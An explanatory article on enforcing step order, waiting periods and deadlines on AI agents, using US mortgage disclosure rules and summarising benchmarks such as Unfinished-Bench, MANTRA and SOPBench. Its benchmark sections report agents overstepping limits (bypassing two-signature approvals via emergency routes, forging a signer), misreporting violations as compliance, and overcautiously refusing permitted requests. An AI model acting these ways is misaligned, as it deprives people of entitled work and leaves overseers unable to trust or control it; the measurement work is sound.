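# Enforcing deadlines, waiting periods and step order on AI agents

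## What do ordering rules, waiting periods and deadlines require of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Its output affects the world through the tools, which are ordinary software functions, such as one that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for such agents. They list software engineering, healthcare and customer service among the fields where agents already work, and warn that agents' actions there can be irreversible.

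Much of that work follows procedures with many rules about time. For example, a clerk must check a caller's identity before opening the file, let a cooling-off period run before releasing the money, and answer a complaint within the month. When an agent takes over the clerk's job, somebody has to decide how to write these rules, which software checks them, and what that software does when the agent is about to break one.

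### The loop and the trace

A tool call is a structured request to run an outside function. It contains the function's name and the values to run it with, such as an order number and a refund amount. The model can write this request but cannot run the function itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agentic system into the model, a tool runner that executes calls, and a runtime that passes text between the two.

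In each turn of the loop, the runtime gives the model its input, and the model generates text. At the start, the input is the prompt, which consists of the operator's instructions and the user's request. The runtime looks for a tool call in the generated text, adds a record of the call to the model's input, and passes the call to the tool runner. The tool runner executes the call against the current state of the tools (such as an order database), which may change that state, and returns an output. The runtime adds the output to the model's input, and the model generates text again.

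A program placed between the model and the tool runner can inspect each proposed call and refuse it before it changes anything outside. The agent can act only while its loop is running. The model does not run between turns, so if a letter is due on Thursday and nothing starts the loop that day, there will be no call to send it.

An agent's trace is the record of its tool calls and their results, in order. Kamath and colleagues include each call's inputs and outputs in the trace, as well as information about the state of the tools, and they count an agent as compliant only if the trace satisfies the rules at every step. Dantas and colleagues similarly use a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the state just before it. Neither definition includes the times of actions. Kamath and colleagues use "temporal" to mean the order of actions, which a sequence without times can capture. A rule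 about three days requires a time-stamped trace, which records when each entry happened. The trace must also include events that are not tool calls, such as a customer's email or the arrival of a document by post, and these appear in it only if software records them.

### Three kinds of rule

An ordering rule allows one step only after another has happened. Kamath and colleagues take their example from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. In one task, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera. A second language model judged the agent's output as a guardrail, but the agent still called the function for order details immediately. It disclosed them without confirming the user's identity, and confirming it afterwards would not have undone the disclosure.

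In the same example, the formal version of the rule requires more than the word "after" suggests. The identity lookup must come earlier in the trace and must have succeeded, the user it found must own the order in question, and the order must exist. An agent that authenticates one customer and then opens another customer's order breaks the rule, even though its steps are in the right sequence.

A waiting period forbids a step until a set time after an earlier event. A deadline demands a step within a set time after an earlier event. With A for the earlier event, at time s, B for the later step, at time t, and d for the length of time, the definitions are:

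- Ordering rule: B may happen at t only if A happened at some s < t.
- Waiting period: B may happen at t only if A happened at some s ≤ t − d.
- Deadline: if A happens at s, B must happen at some t with s ≤ t ≤ s + d.

Ordering rules and waiting periods restrict when an agent may take a step, but they never require it to take that step. An agent that does nothing therefore complies with every ordering rule and waiting period, but misses every deadline whose clock has started.

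Suppose a mortgage lender gives an agent tools for charging fees, sending documents and closing loans. Its traces could go wrong in these ways:

| Rule | Trace | Moment of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule: no application fee before the borrower has the cost estimate | Monday 9:00, application arrives; 9:02, agent charges fee; 9:05, agent hands over estimate | The call at 9:02 |
| Waiting period: no closing until the seventh business day after the estimate goes out | Monday June 1, agent sends estimate; Friday June 5, agent closes loan | The call on June 5 |
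| Deadline: estimate goes out within three business days of the application | Monday June 1, application arrives; Friday June 5, agent sends estimate | The end of Thursday June 4, when the trace has no entry |

A program can refuse the early fee and the early closing after the agent proposes them and before they are executed. On Thursday night there is no call to refuse, because the agent misses the deadline by not acting. Refusing the late call on Friday would only delay the estimate further, so blocking calls cannot by itself ensure that the agent meets a deadline.

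### The mortgage example

These traces simplify a real procedure in which all three kinds of rule occur together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, publishes the legal text with official comments as *§ 1026.19 Certain mortgage and variable-rate transactions*, part of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules discussed here cover loans secured by real property, except reverse mortgages and open-ended credit lines, and involve two documents. The Loan Estimate gives the borrower good-faith estimates of the loan's terms and costs, and the Closing Disclosure gives the actual terms and costs. The regulation measures time back from "consummation", which the CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* defines as the moment the borrower becomes contractually bound. This is usually the closing.

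The lender must deliver or mail the Loan Estimate no later than the third business day after it receives the application. An application counts as received once the lender has six facts: the borrower's name, income and social security number, the property's address and estimated value, and the loan amount. In a CFPB example, a lender's form has 20 questions. The three-day period starts if a borrower answers only the six required questions and promises the other 14 for the next day, but not if a borrower answers nine and leaves out the social security number. An agent that waits for a complete form before it records an application would therefore start counting too late. No Loan Estimate is due if, within the three business days, the borrower withdraws or the lender finds that it cannot approve the loan on the terms requested.

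The Loan Estimate must also go out at least seven business days before closing. The regulation words this as a deadline for sending the document, but the official comments call it a waiting period, and it works as one for an agent. Once the estimate is out, the rule only limits how soon the loan may close, so the lender can always comply by closing later. In the CFPB's example, a Loan Estimate delivered or mailed on Monday, June 1 allows closing on or after Tuesday, June 9.

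A second waiting period applies to the Closing Disclosure, which the borrower must receive at least three business days before closing. This wait starts at receipt, whereas the seven-day wait starts at delivery or mailing. If the lender sends the document by any means other than handing it over in person, including email, the regulation treats the borrower as having received it three business days after it was sent, unless the lender has evidence of earlier receipt. If an agent emails the Closing Disclosure on a Monday and the borrower acknowledges it that day, this second wait allows closing on Thursday. Without an acknowledgement, the presumed date of receipt is Thursday and the earliest closing is the following Monday, so the trace has to show the borrower's reply as well as the sent email.

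The three-day wait restarts only if the annual percentage rate becomes inaccurate, the loan product changes, or the lender adds a prepayment penalty. Small changes in the rate do not restart it. In the CFPB's example, the disclosed rate is 7.00 percent. A rate of 7.10 percent at closing does not affect the schedule, but 7.15 percent requires a corrected disclosure and a new wait. Removing a prepayment penalty does not restart the wait, and most other corrections need only reach the borrower by the time of closing. After a restart, a program that checks only whether the borrower received some Closing Disclosure three business days ago will find the original one and let the loan close too early. It has to check the latest disclosure that contained one of these three changes.

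The procedure also has rules that concern only the order of steps. Nobody may charge the borrower a fee, except a reasonable one for a credit report, until the borrower has received the Loan Estimate and indicated an intent to proceed. Silence does not count as intent, so an agent may not send the estimate, wait a few days and then bill for an appraisal. Another rule bars the lender from issuing a revised Loan Estimate on or after the day it provides the Closing Disclosure.

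That prohibition can conflict with a deadline. When a lender and a borrower fix the interest rate after the first Loan Estimate, the lender must send a revised one within three business days. But if they fix the rate after the Closing Disclosure has gone out, the lender is also forbidden to send a revised Loan Estimate. The official comments resolve this by having the lender send a corrected Closing Disclosure instead, if the old one has become inaccurate. An agent given only the two rules would have no way to comply with both.

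The term "business day" has two meanings. For the three-day Loan Estimate deadline, it is a day on which the lender's offices are open for substantially all of their business. For both waiting periods, it is any calendar day except Sundays and federal legal holidays. A Saturday that isn't a holiday therefore always counts towards the waits, but it counts towards the deadline only at lenders that are fully open on Saturdays. If an application arrives on a Friday, the Loan Estimate is due on Tuesday at such a lender and on Wednesday at one that closes for the weekend. When July 4 falls on a Saturday, as it did in 2026, federal offices may close on Friday, July 3, but the CFPB still counts that Friday as a business day for the waits.

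The calendar can change during a waiting period. On June 17, 2021, a new law made June 19 a federal holiday with immediate effect. The CFPB's *Impact of the 2021 Juneteenth Holiday on Certain Closed-End Mortgage Requirements* (2021) established that the definition in force when a period begins governs the whole period. A Loan Estimate mailed on June 14 therefore allowed closing on June 22, with June 19 counted as a business day. Lenders that treated June 19 as a holiday and closed a day later also complied, because the rules permit a longer wait. Counting too many days is thus safe for a waiting period but can cause a missed deadline.

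A borrower can waive or shorten either waiting period in a genuine personal financial emergency, such as an imminent foreclosure sale that the new loan would prevent. The borrower must have received the relevant disclosures and must give the lender a dated written statement that describes the emergency and specifically modifies or waives the wait. All borrowers who are primarily liable must sign the statement, and lenders may not use a printed form for it. In the CFPB's example, a borrower who receives the Loan Estimate and waives the seven-day wait on Monday, June 1 can receive the Closing Disclosure on Tuesday and close on Friday, June 5. The three-day wait still applies unless the borrower waives that too. A program can check the statement's date and signatures, but somebody has to judge from the circumstances whether the emergency is genuine.

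The time limits may change. In July 2026 the Bureau asked the public about reforming these disclosure rules, and its questions covered the three-day deadline and both waiting periods, according to *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights*, by the law firm Cooley. As of October 15, 2026, the industry was still waiting for a revision, according to Sexton (2026), in *Industry disappointed CFPB hasn't done more on LO comp, TRID*.

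### Where a rule can be applied

A lender that wants its agent to keep these rules can apply them at five places:

- The operator can state the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, which models often fail to do.
- The model's developer can train it towards following rules before anyone deploys it, as in Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles.
- While the model is still generating a call, software can check the unfinished text against the rule and make the model choose again, as Kamath and colleagues do.
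- At the boundary where calls are executed, a program can compare each finished proposal with the trace and refuse it before the tool runner receives it.
- The process that surrounds the agent can store the order of steps and the running clocks itself and call on the model only for the step at hand, so that it can still act on a Thursday when the agent proposes nothing.

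## How often do agents break a procedure they have been told to follow?

Agents that have only the wording of a rule to go by vary widely in how often they break it. In tests from November 2026, twelve models worked on the same tasks with a rule in an internal document and an instruction to finish the job. The best model broke the rule in 1 percent of its runs and the worst in 90 percent.

Studies of this question measure task success and compliance. Task success is the share of runs that reach the required outcome, whether or not the agent followed the procedure. The compliance rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule, whatever the outcome. Some benchmarks report only task success, and others combine the two into a single pass rate.

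### Breaking a rule to finish the job

The November tests come from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 97 scenarios in simulated organisations, each with a staff directory, internal documents, chat and work tools. A user gives the agent an everyday assignment and leaves. The agent cannot finish the assignment without touching an item it has to leave alone, such as a payment that still lacks one of its two signatures or a software release that awaits approval. The people who could approve the item are away until the task ends, so the agent can comply only by doing part of the work, then stopping and reporting.

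Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the user states the rule in the instruction. In the second, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task refers to, and the work tools show whether the rule applies to an item. The third has no rule and is there to detect agents that are too cautious. Each version has two variants, for a total of 582 tasks.

The researchers ran the tasks that contain a rule both with and without what they call persistence. In the persistent runs, the prompt told the agent to keep going until the job was done. If the agent stopped early, the software sent it up to six reminders to continue, each with a notice that it did not come from the user. The researchers tested twelve open models, ten of them from 2026, in 13,968 runs in total. Software detected violations from the tools' logs and the final state of the data, without using the agent's reports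 about itself.

On average, agents broke rules stated by the user in 4.7 percent of runs without persistence and 8.5 percent with it. For the same rules in a document, the figures were 32.2 and 43.6 percent. The averages conceal two very different groups of models:

| Model | Rule in document | Rule in document, persistent | Rule from user | Rule from user, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
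| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8% | 82.0% | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.9% | 79.9% | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2% | 13.9% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.6% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
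| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Model size does not explain the split. Without persistence, Gemma 4 31B broke document rules about thirty times as often as Qwen 3.8 27B, although the two have similar numbers of parameters.

In 98.3 percent of the document-rule violations under persistence, the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of the transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before it acted. Agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal, which they did in 83 percent of the sampled violations. In 20 percent, the agent assumed that the tool would block any wrong action. Operators who combine a permissive tool with a strict manual can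 therefore expect some agents to assume that an action is allowed if the tool permits it, even when the manual forbids it.

Moving a rule from the manual into the instruction had a larger effect than removing persistence. This is the easiest improvement for an operator who can only give the agent written instructions, though Gemma 4 31B under persistence still broke one in eight user-stated rules.

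The extra violations under persistence seem to come from the instruction to finish. Half of them occurred before the software had sent any reminder. When Lee and colleagues sent only the automated notice, without the sentence telling the agent to continue, 23 of 24 comparisons showed no significant difference in violations from runs without persistence. Persistence had the largest effect on rules about approvals, reviews and permitted times for changes, which agents evaded by using an emergency option. The violation rate for such rules in documents rose from 28.6 to 50.9 percent.

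A similar incident happened outside a benchmark and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the report, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up, and they increasingly used forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. Impossible tasks contributed to the incident, and *Unfinished-Bench* deliberately includes them.

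Every task with a rule in the study sets that rule against the goal, which most real assignments do not do, so the study's percentages do not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The study also used only one agent framework and no proprietary models. It used prompts to make agents persistent, but developers can also train persistence into a model.

The agents did not reliably report their violations. In the 178 sampled violations, the agent claimed to have complied in 60 cases and disclosed the violation in 67. In most of the rest, it described the action without calling it a violation. One agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, published a status update without the required sign-off and notified 6,412 email subscribers. Its final report listed the update as a draft still awaiting approval. To know whether an agent followed the procedure, an operator has to check the trace.

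### Skipped steps and early steps

Agents also break procedures when the rule doesn't conflict with the task. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) generated tests without such a conflict from written manuals. Three of their six domains are the airline, retail and telecom policies of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The others are corporate purchasing and travel, aircraft cabin safety, and the doctor's job in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. The longest manual has 16,644 words, and the number of tools ranges from 13 to 148.

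For each task, a language model writes a list of checks on the trace. A check may require a certain call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another. Since the model may get these checks wrong, it separately writes a formal description of the procedure, and a logic solver searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the description give different results. The system repairs such conflicts or sets the task aside. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed this process and a final human inspection. Software can then grade any trace without using a language model.

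Anand and colleagues ran every task five times on each of six small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6. An attempt passed only if it satisfied every check, and no model passed consistently. GPT-5.4-mini, which did best in the telecom domain, passed 56.8 percent of attempts there and passed all five attempts on 45.2 percent of tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have passed all five attempts on only about 6 percent of them. Instead, it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so rerunning a failed task is unlikely to help much.

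Across all models and domains, the agents failed 10,895 checks:

| Type of failed check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| An ordering check failed because its reference step never happened | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent met none of several permitted alternatives | 105 | 1% |

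Most of the missing calls were lookups. In retail, agents failed to fetch an item's details 615 times, and in corporate purchasing they failed to check the inventory 449 times.

The 2 percent for wrong order counts only traces that contain both steps, so it may understate how often agents break ordering rules. An agent breaks such a rule whether it checks the stock after ordering a monitor or never checks it at all, but MANTRA can record the second case as a missing call, a missing reference step or a forbidden call, depending on how its check is worded. Some missing calls, however, are unfinished work rather than broken rules. GPT-OSS, the least stable of the six models, crashed in 7.6 percent of its attempts.

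As a second, more direct measure of premature steps, Anand and colleagues counted how often an agent changed something before it had looked anything up. In the cabin-safety domain, the rates for the five models they list ranged from 35 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66 percent for Gemma 4. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, did this in 38 percent of its cabin-safety attempts but never in the airline or retail domains.

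In one retail task, a customer wants to swap one item in an order for another and charge the difference to a stored payment method. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and changed nothing. It passed all five attempts. Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen3 looked up the order and immediately called the function to modify it, and both failed all five.

The researchers suggest that prompting or further training could teach smaller models to read before they write, but they did not test this. Two facts also weaken the evidence that this habit explains success. First, skipping a mandatory lookup counts as a failed check, so the scoring tends to favor agents that look things up. Second, in retail, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also never wrote before reading, but Qwen3.6 did better than both. It made more lookups, averaging 4.13 per successful retail attempt, compared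 with at most 2.56 for the other models.

### Wrong branches

Many procedures prescribe different steps for different circumstances. In MANTRA's purchasing manual, an employee who requests a monitor gets it from the warehouse if it is in stock, and the agent may create a purchase order only if it is not. Agents created forbidden purchase orders in 178 failed checks, made forbidden travel bookings in 96, and, in the medical domain, ordered a vitamin test that the case did not call for in 91. Anand and colleagues trace many of these errors to skipped lookups, since an agent that has not checked the stock cannot know which step applies.

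The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often took the wrong branch of a procedure even though they knew which one applied. Many of the simulated tools have an emergency option that the internal documents reserve for particular situations, none of which occurs in the tasks. In 52 of the 178 sampled violations, the agent used this option after the tool had blocked the normal route, and in 11 more it did so without trying the normal route first. An agent must give a written reason each time it uses an emergency option, but it can always write one.

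In one such run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The procedure included an emergency route, but only for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned. When the tool blocked the normal payment, the agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised signer, and the tool rejected that too. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automated reminder, it noted in its reasoning that the emergency route was for returned payments, but used it anyway. When the user stated the two-signature rule in the instruction, the same model did not use the emergency route, even after all six reminders.

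### Refusing permitted work

An agent can also err by refusing a request that the procedure allows. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for both errors. "SOP" stands for standard operating procedure, an organisation's written instructions for routine work. The June 2025 version has more than 900 test cases and 167 tools in seven service domains: a bank, a vehicle licensing office, a healthcare provider, a hotel, a library, a university and an online shop.

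*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail for an earlier version with 663 tasks in five domains. Each procedure is written both as text for the agent to read and as program code that gives the correct answer. A procedure attaches conditions to an action: a single condition, several that must all hold, several of which one is enough, or a chain that the agent has to verify in a fixed order. For example, the licensing office may book a driving test only for someone who is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. The researchers make some conditions true and others false to generate requests that the agent should carry out and requests that it should turn down.

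A case passes only if the agent's run passes three checks against the program code. The conditions for each action must hold when the agent takes that action. The final database must match the one the code would have produced. The agent must also have made the required verification calls before each action, so that it can't pass by guessing correctly without checking. The software tests this against a graph of steps and their prerequisites.

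Among the 18 models in the June 2025 version, reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best. Other powerful models passed 30 to 50 percent of cases, and small ones did much worse. Pressure from the user lowered pass rates further. In the earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in the healthcare domain fell to about 25 percent when users tried to persuade it not to follow the rules.

Amazon has a separate benchmark with almost the same name, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025). Human experts wrote the initial procedures, basing them on real industrial ones. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helped refine them and design the accompanying data, and experts checked the results. The 2026 version contains more than 2,000 tasks in 12 business domains, including healthcare, logistics and finance, and the models tested include Claude 4.5 Opus. Each task comes with a narrowly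 scoped procedure, so the agent does not have to work out which few rules in a long manual apply to the request, as it does in MANTRA.

A combined pass rate does not show whether an agent does too much or too little. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) measures the two errors separately on a sample of SOPBench tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent correctly held back on 94 percent of forbidden requests. It completed only 64 percent of permitted ones, down from 91 percent without the procedure, so the written rules made it safer partly by making it refuse legitimate customers.

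Other benchmarks show milder forms of the same problem. In MANTRA's three customer-service domains, agents failed 224 checks by transferring the customer to a human when they should have dealt with the request under the policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in text without calling a tool in a fifth of its cabin safety failures. When no rule in *Unfinished-Bench* prohibited an action that weakened a security setting, agents still did not complete it in about a third of runs, although in some of these they may have been unable to do it rather than being cautious.

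An agent's refusal to act can cause a missed deadline, as when a mortgage agent wrongly declines to send a Loan Estimate. Such refusals are easy to overlook in a system designed to stop bad actions.

### Right outcomes by the wrong procedure

τ²-bench grades an agent by the final state of the database. If the policy demands a check before a refund and the agent skips it, the database may look exactly the same as it would have after a compliant refund. To find out how often this happens, Xiao and colleagues graded 4,464 recorded τ²-bench traces with ContrAgent, their program for checking traces against formal rules. They took 37 rules from the written policies and left out those that depend on facts in the customer database. The four models date from the first half of 2025, and each attempted every task four times.

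| Model | Domain | Right outcome on all four tries | No rule broken on all four tries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Retail | 59.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | Airline | 36.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | Telecom | 25.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Retail | 52.6% | 88.6% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Airline | 40.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Telecom | 19.3% | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Retail | 38.6% | 23.7% | 13.2% |
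| GPT-4.1-mini | Airline | 26.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Telecom | 17.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Retail | 45.6% | 92.1% | 41.2% |
| o4-mini | Airline | 38.0% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | Telecom | 26.3% | 14.9% | 12.3% |

Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome on all four tries in 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking a rule. A single rule accounts for this. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97 to 99 percent of its successful traces.

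Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant tries rises to 59 percent in retail, 26 percent in airline and 19 percent in telecom. The gap between outcome and procedure almost vanishes in retail but remains about 10 percentage points in airline and 6 in telecom. The rule about mixed turns has some purpose, since an agent that writes to the customer before it sees the tool's result may announce something that then fails. But breaking it is usually much less serious than issuing a refund without a required check, even though both get a score of zero.

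Other models had more substantial gaps between getting the right result and following the procedure. In telecom, o4-mini broke an ordering rule in 46 percent of its successful traces by acting before it had looked up the customer's data usage. GPT-4.1-mini got the right outcome on all four tries in 38.6 percent of retail tasks, but only about a third of those were free of violations. Models also followed the rules without getting the right result. In retail, o4-mini broke no rule in any of its four tries on 92.1 percent of tasks, yet it got the right result every time on fewer than half of them.

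*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a similar figure using AgentPex, a tool that grades traces with a language model. According to Xiao and colleagues, AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 83 percent of the Claude traces that τ²-bench had given full marks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this pattern "corrupt success". Such figures depend heavily on which rules the grader counts. The Claude 3.7 result shows that a trivial rule can raise the violation rate from a modest share of traces to nearly all of them, so the rate is hard to interpret without a breakdown by rule.

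### More rules, longer tasks and newer models

Adding conditions to a procedure makes it harder for a prompted agent to follow, and in the available data the agent mainly responds by refusing more requests. Xiao and colleagues sorted their SOPBench results for Gemini 2.5 Flash by the number of conditions in the procedure. The prompted agent completed 87 percent of permitted requests when there were one or two conditions, but only 18 percent when there were ten or more. The share of forbidden requests it handled correctly fell much less, from 100 to 84 percent. Earlier models also did worse on SOPBench as the conditions became more complex.

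The length of the manual seems to matter less. In MANTRA, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen3 passed more single attempts in cabin safety than in any of the τ²-bench domains, although the cabin-safety manual is more than ten times as long as the retail and airline policies. But GPT-OSS did slightly better in retail and clearly better in telecom than in cabin safety. Anand and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the τ²-bench domains to their tools. Airline tools take 2.6 parameters on average and as many as 11, while cabin-safety tools take about one on average and never more than four. This explanation is plausible, but six domains are too few to establish it.

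None of these studies varied task length alone. In *Unfinished-Bench*, persistence raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, and violations also rose, but the agents had also been told to finish. The notice sent without that instruction produced few extra violations but also few extra tool calls, so it does not show whether longer runs alone increase violations.

Results on older models overstate how often the best current ones break rules. Xiao and colleagues also examined recorded SOPBench traces from 23 models and counted those in which the agent completed a forbidden action. They found 417 such traces for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 322 for GPT-4o and 240 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 14 for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because they do not give the number of traces per model, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 30 to 50 percent pass rates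 on SOPBench therefore describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

However, some recent models still break rules often. All three Gemma 4 models and Muse Glimmer were released in 2026, and each broke document rules in at least half of its *Unfinished-Bench* runs. GLM 5.3 followed written rules almost every time, even under pressure to finish. At its violation rate of 1 percent, an agent that faced this conflict 10,000 times in a year would still break the rule about 100 times.

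These figures provide little evidence of how often agents break waiting periods or miss deadlines. MANTRA's checks and the 37 τ²-bench rules concern which calls the agent makes, with what values and in what order. *Unfinished-Bench* runs on a simulated clock, but waiting never makes a forbidden step permissible, so it cannot show whether an agent would wait a required three days and then act on time.

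## How well do agents keep track of elapsed time?

An agent that has to wait three days must find out the current date, work out when the wait ends, and remember to take the next step afterward. If it has a deadline, it must also estimate roughly how long its own work will take. These abilities are separate, and a clock tool (a function that returns the current time) fully takes care of only the first, finding out the date.

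### What a model can know about time

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. The sequence gives the order of events, but as Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoState*, a token's position does not measure elapsed time. Unless the text mentions the time, two consecutive messages look the same to the model whether they are three seconds or three days apart. The surrounding software can timestamp each message or report how much time remains, or the agent can call a clock tool.

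A timestamp gives a model no information about its own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, notes that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but nothing in the input shows how fast the model is running. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on consumer hardware. To check a clock during a long stretch of reasoning, the model has to stop and make a tool call, and the answer starts to go out of date as soon as the model resumes.

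### Reading a clock and using the answer

An agent can have the correct time in its input and still act as if no time had passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent looks something up, time passes, and the user asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it were still valid. The agent can answer from the old result or call the tool again. Stock prices go stale within seconds or minutes, whereas an airline's baggage policy may stay the same for months.

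Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the final delay. The delays average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly favored one choice. The score is the average of how often the agent called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it didn't call the tool when they didn't want it to, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

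The researchers tested 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. Most models called the tool more often when they had timestamps, even when people didn't want a new call. They also called it more often in longer conversations, whether the delay was minutes or days. They may therefore have used the number of turns as a rough measure of elapsed time.

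Most models did no better when the software also wrote out the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most 4 percentage points, so subtracting one timestamp from another was not the main obstacle. The Qwen3 models seem to have ignored the time information, since fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to refresh information helped o3 and o4-mini substantially, but few other models. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards the responses people prefer, worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

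These scores also depend on judging how quickly information ages, which a rule with a fixed limit does not require. Siavoshian and colleagues tested fixed limits with prompts that state, for example, how long a stored result remains valid. The model must choose the right action for the elapsed time. A small model trained on this task, with timestamps in its prompt, chose correctly 98.9 percent of the time. The researchers still recommend ordinary code for simple expiry and deadline checks, because it is more transparent and reliable.

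An agent also has to change its behavior as a deadline approaches. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation counted speaking time against the limit at 150 words per minute. Some pairs were told the limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn.

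Giving GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents a countdown of the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4 to 32 percent. Offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but agents that had it accepted them more often. When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations, so it could negotiate under a limit if it could count the units in its own input.

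Repeatedly telling agents that the deadline was approaching, without giving a number, produced more deals than an exact countdown did. Sehgal and colleagues also tried repeating the original limit at every turn and, separately, telling agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with separate baselines for the two experiments because the models' results drifted between test periods.

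| Help given | Model | Limit stated once | With this help | With countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit repeated every turn | GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Limit repeated every turn | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Limit repeated every turn | GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Agent estimates the time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Agent estimates the time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
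| Agent estimates the time | GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

In the main experiment, the countdown produced a statistically significant gain in only five of ten model configurations, partly because several almost never reached a deal. Showing the remaining time is a sensible default, but operators need to test the wording on the model they use.

### Computing a date

Even with a clock, an agent usually has to calculate some other date to apply a rule. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such calculations, including ones that involve time zones, business days and daylight saving. On the night the clocks go forward, for instance, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano gave the exact answer 73 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 58 percent, while four small open models scored between 10 and 28 percent. Some errors were only in the answer's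 format. The benchmark tested small models without tools, so it is only weak evidence of how well the strongest agents would do.

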